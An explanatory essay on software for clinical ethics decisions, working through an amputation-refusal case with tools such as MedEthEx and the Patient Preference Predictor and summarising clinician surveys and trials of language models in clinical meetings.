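A hospital team might have half an hour to decide what to do for a 70-year-old woman with diabetes and gangrene in one foot. The surgeon wants to amputate below the knee, because otherwise she will probably die within weeks. She refuses. The surgeon thinks morphine is clouding her mind, the day nurse thinks she means it, and the patient's daughter is begging the staff to persuade her to have the operation.

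A surgeon and a nurse disagree about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The surgeon consults MedEthEx and enters the refusal as less than fully autonomous, so the program advises trying again to change her mind. The nurse changes that one answer, and the program advises accepting the refusal. The team now knows that the disagreement is about the patient's state of mind, not about how much her wishes should count. If the surgeon alone had used the program, the others would have heard only the advice to try again, and the meeting might have ended there.

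**Precedents.** A search of the hospital's records finds two similar cases. One man refused the same operation because his brother had died after it, but changed his mind when a doctor explained how his case differed from his brother's. Another patient kept refusing for two weeks, whether or not she was taking strong painkillers, and the staff accepted her decision and kept her comfortable. When the team tries to decide which patient this woman resembles, they realize that nobody knows why she is refusing.

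A third program prompts the team with questions about what the patient thinks will happen if she keeps her foot, whether she refused before her first dose of morphine, and who was in the room when she did. The night nurse, who has not spoken until now, remembers that the patient said no on the evening she arrived, before she had been given anything. Somebody goes to ask the patient the remaining questions.

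A team that had all three programs would do best to start with the questions and leave the verdict until last. The questions and precedents reveal missing facts, and the verdict is only as good as the facts people enter. By then, a verdict that matches the team's view adds little, but a conflicting one gives the team a reason to look again, provided that it can find out why they differ. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* (2026) makes it a condition of using clinical decision software that the team responsible for the patient understand the basis for any output that conflicts with the professionals' view. MedEthEx's readable rule meets this condition more easily than METHAD's network.

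Stroud and Sharp suggest that AI agents could also draft notes of a team's discussions, but they are unsure whether the notes would capture subtle disagreement. In this case, the notes should show that the surgeon still had doubts, because the patient's daughter may later ask whether everyone agreed.

### What would clinicians accept?

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. The doctors imagined that their hospital's computer system could predict, from the medical record, what such a patient would want. In this scenario, staff or relatives could use the prediction when there was no valid advance directive and they knew little about the patient's wishes. The doctors rated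 statements on a five-point scale, then wrote about the opportunities and risks they expected.

They did not reject the idea, but they were wary of it and thought more highly of human ethics services. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace how the program had reached its result. About 82% worked in a hospital that offered ethics counselling, and 59% of those had used it. Of those without access, 92% wanted it. These were the most common written answers:

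| Opportunities | Doctors | Risks | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Loss of humanity in decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Over-reliance, especially by inexperienced doctors | 55 |
| Other improvements to the process | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

The most common hope was to save time, but some doctors thought the time was well spent. One valued ethics meetings because "one pauses as a treatment team and relatives" to ask whether the treatment is doing any good and whether the patient would want it. A hospital that bought a program to shorten these meetings could lose that pause.

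The survey recruited doctors online, so its respondents may have been friendlier to technology than most doctors. They also judged a program none of them had used.

An earlier study from the same research group, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023), collected the reasons for and against from 44 papers, of which 20 were commentaries and only one was based on empirical research. Supporters expected AI programs to predict patients' wishes more accurately, ease the strain on relatives, and help small hospitals that have no ethics service. Critics feared that statistics would replace deliberation, that staff would lose their ethical sensitivity, and that a hospital might adjust a program to suit its budget. The review doesn't judge how good these reasons are, and it found almost nothing on how people and programs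 would work together, which is what a team most needs to know.

Of the five tools the papers discussed, only METHAD weighs moral principles, and it was the only one anybody had built. One of the others would assess the risks of surgery, and the remaining three would predict what a patient wants.

The best known of these is the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Large surveys would record people's circumstances, values and choices in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would choose. Most people never write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) adds that existing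 directives often don't cover the situation that arises. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that the decision then usually falls to relatives, who often guess wrongly and find the task very stressful.

Predicting a patient's choice is a different task from weighing duties. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides decisions made on a patient's behalf into a factual part, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral part, the claim that this choice ought to be followed. A predictor helps only with the factual part. If it estimates that 80% of people similar to an unconscious man would refuse a ventilator, his doctors still have to decide whether 80% is enough to let him die, and what to do if his wife is sure he is in the other 20%. In an earlier study that the German survey cites, patients supported using a predictor but wanted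 their relatives' view to prevail when the two differed.

Researchers can test a predictor by comparing its estimates with the stated wishes of people who are able to decide. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites research showing that about 30% of patients change their preferences in unpredictable ways, so the test is imperfect, but no similar test exists for a program that weighs duties. The woman with gangrene also needs no predictor, because she can say what she wants, and her doctors have to decide how much weight to give it. The survey is therefore only weak evidence about how doctors would respond to a program like MedEthEx, and they might well be warier of a program that judges than of one that predicts.

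More recent studies of clinical AI in general have found similar caution. Of the 57 acute-care staff who answered the survey in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 54% called AI helpful but supplementary. About 75% trusted it for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care, where many of the hardest ethical decisions arise. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (2026), a review of research on mental health care, found clinicians more receptive when the professional kept the judgement and responsibility. A trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), a study of German general practice, thought that AI has no morals or ethics and that this part "stays completely with us".

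Two trials have used language models in real clinical meetings, though for medical rather than ethical advice. *Prospective Evaluation of Large Language Model Integration* (2026) reports that 21 of the 25 people who completed a questionnaire after a conference on blood disorders found the model's contribution at least somewhat valuable. They rated it most highly for finding references and suggesting alternative diagnoses, both of which they could check. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), the models' recommendations were not good enough to replace those of the cancer specialists. But in one case a model flagged a pending examination that the specialists might otherwise have overlooked. An ethical adviser would help in much the same way if it prompted the team to check whether the woman with gangrene had refused before her first dose of morphine.
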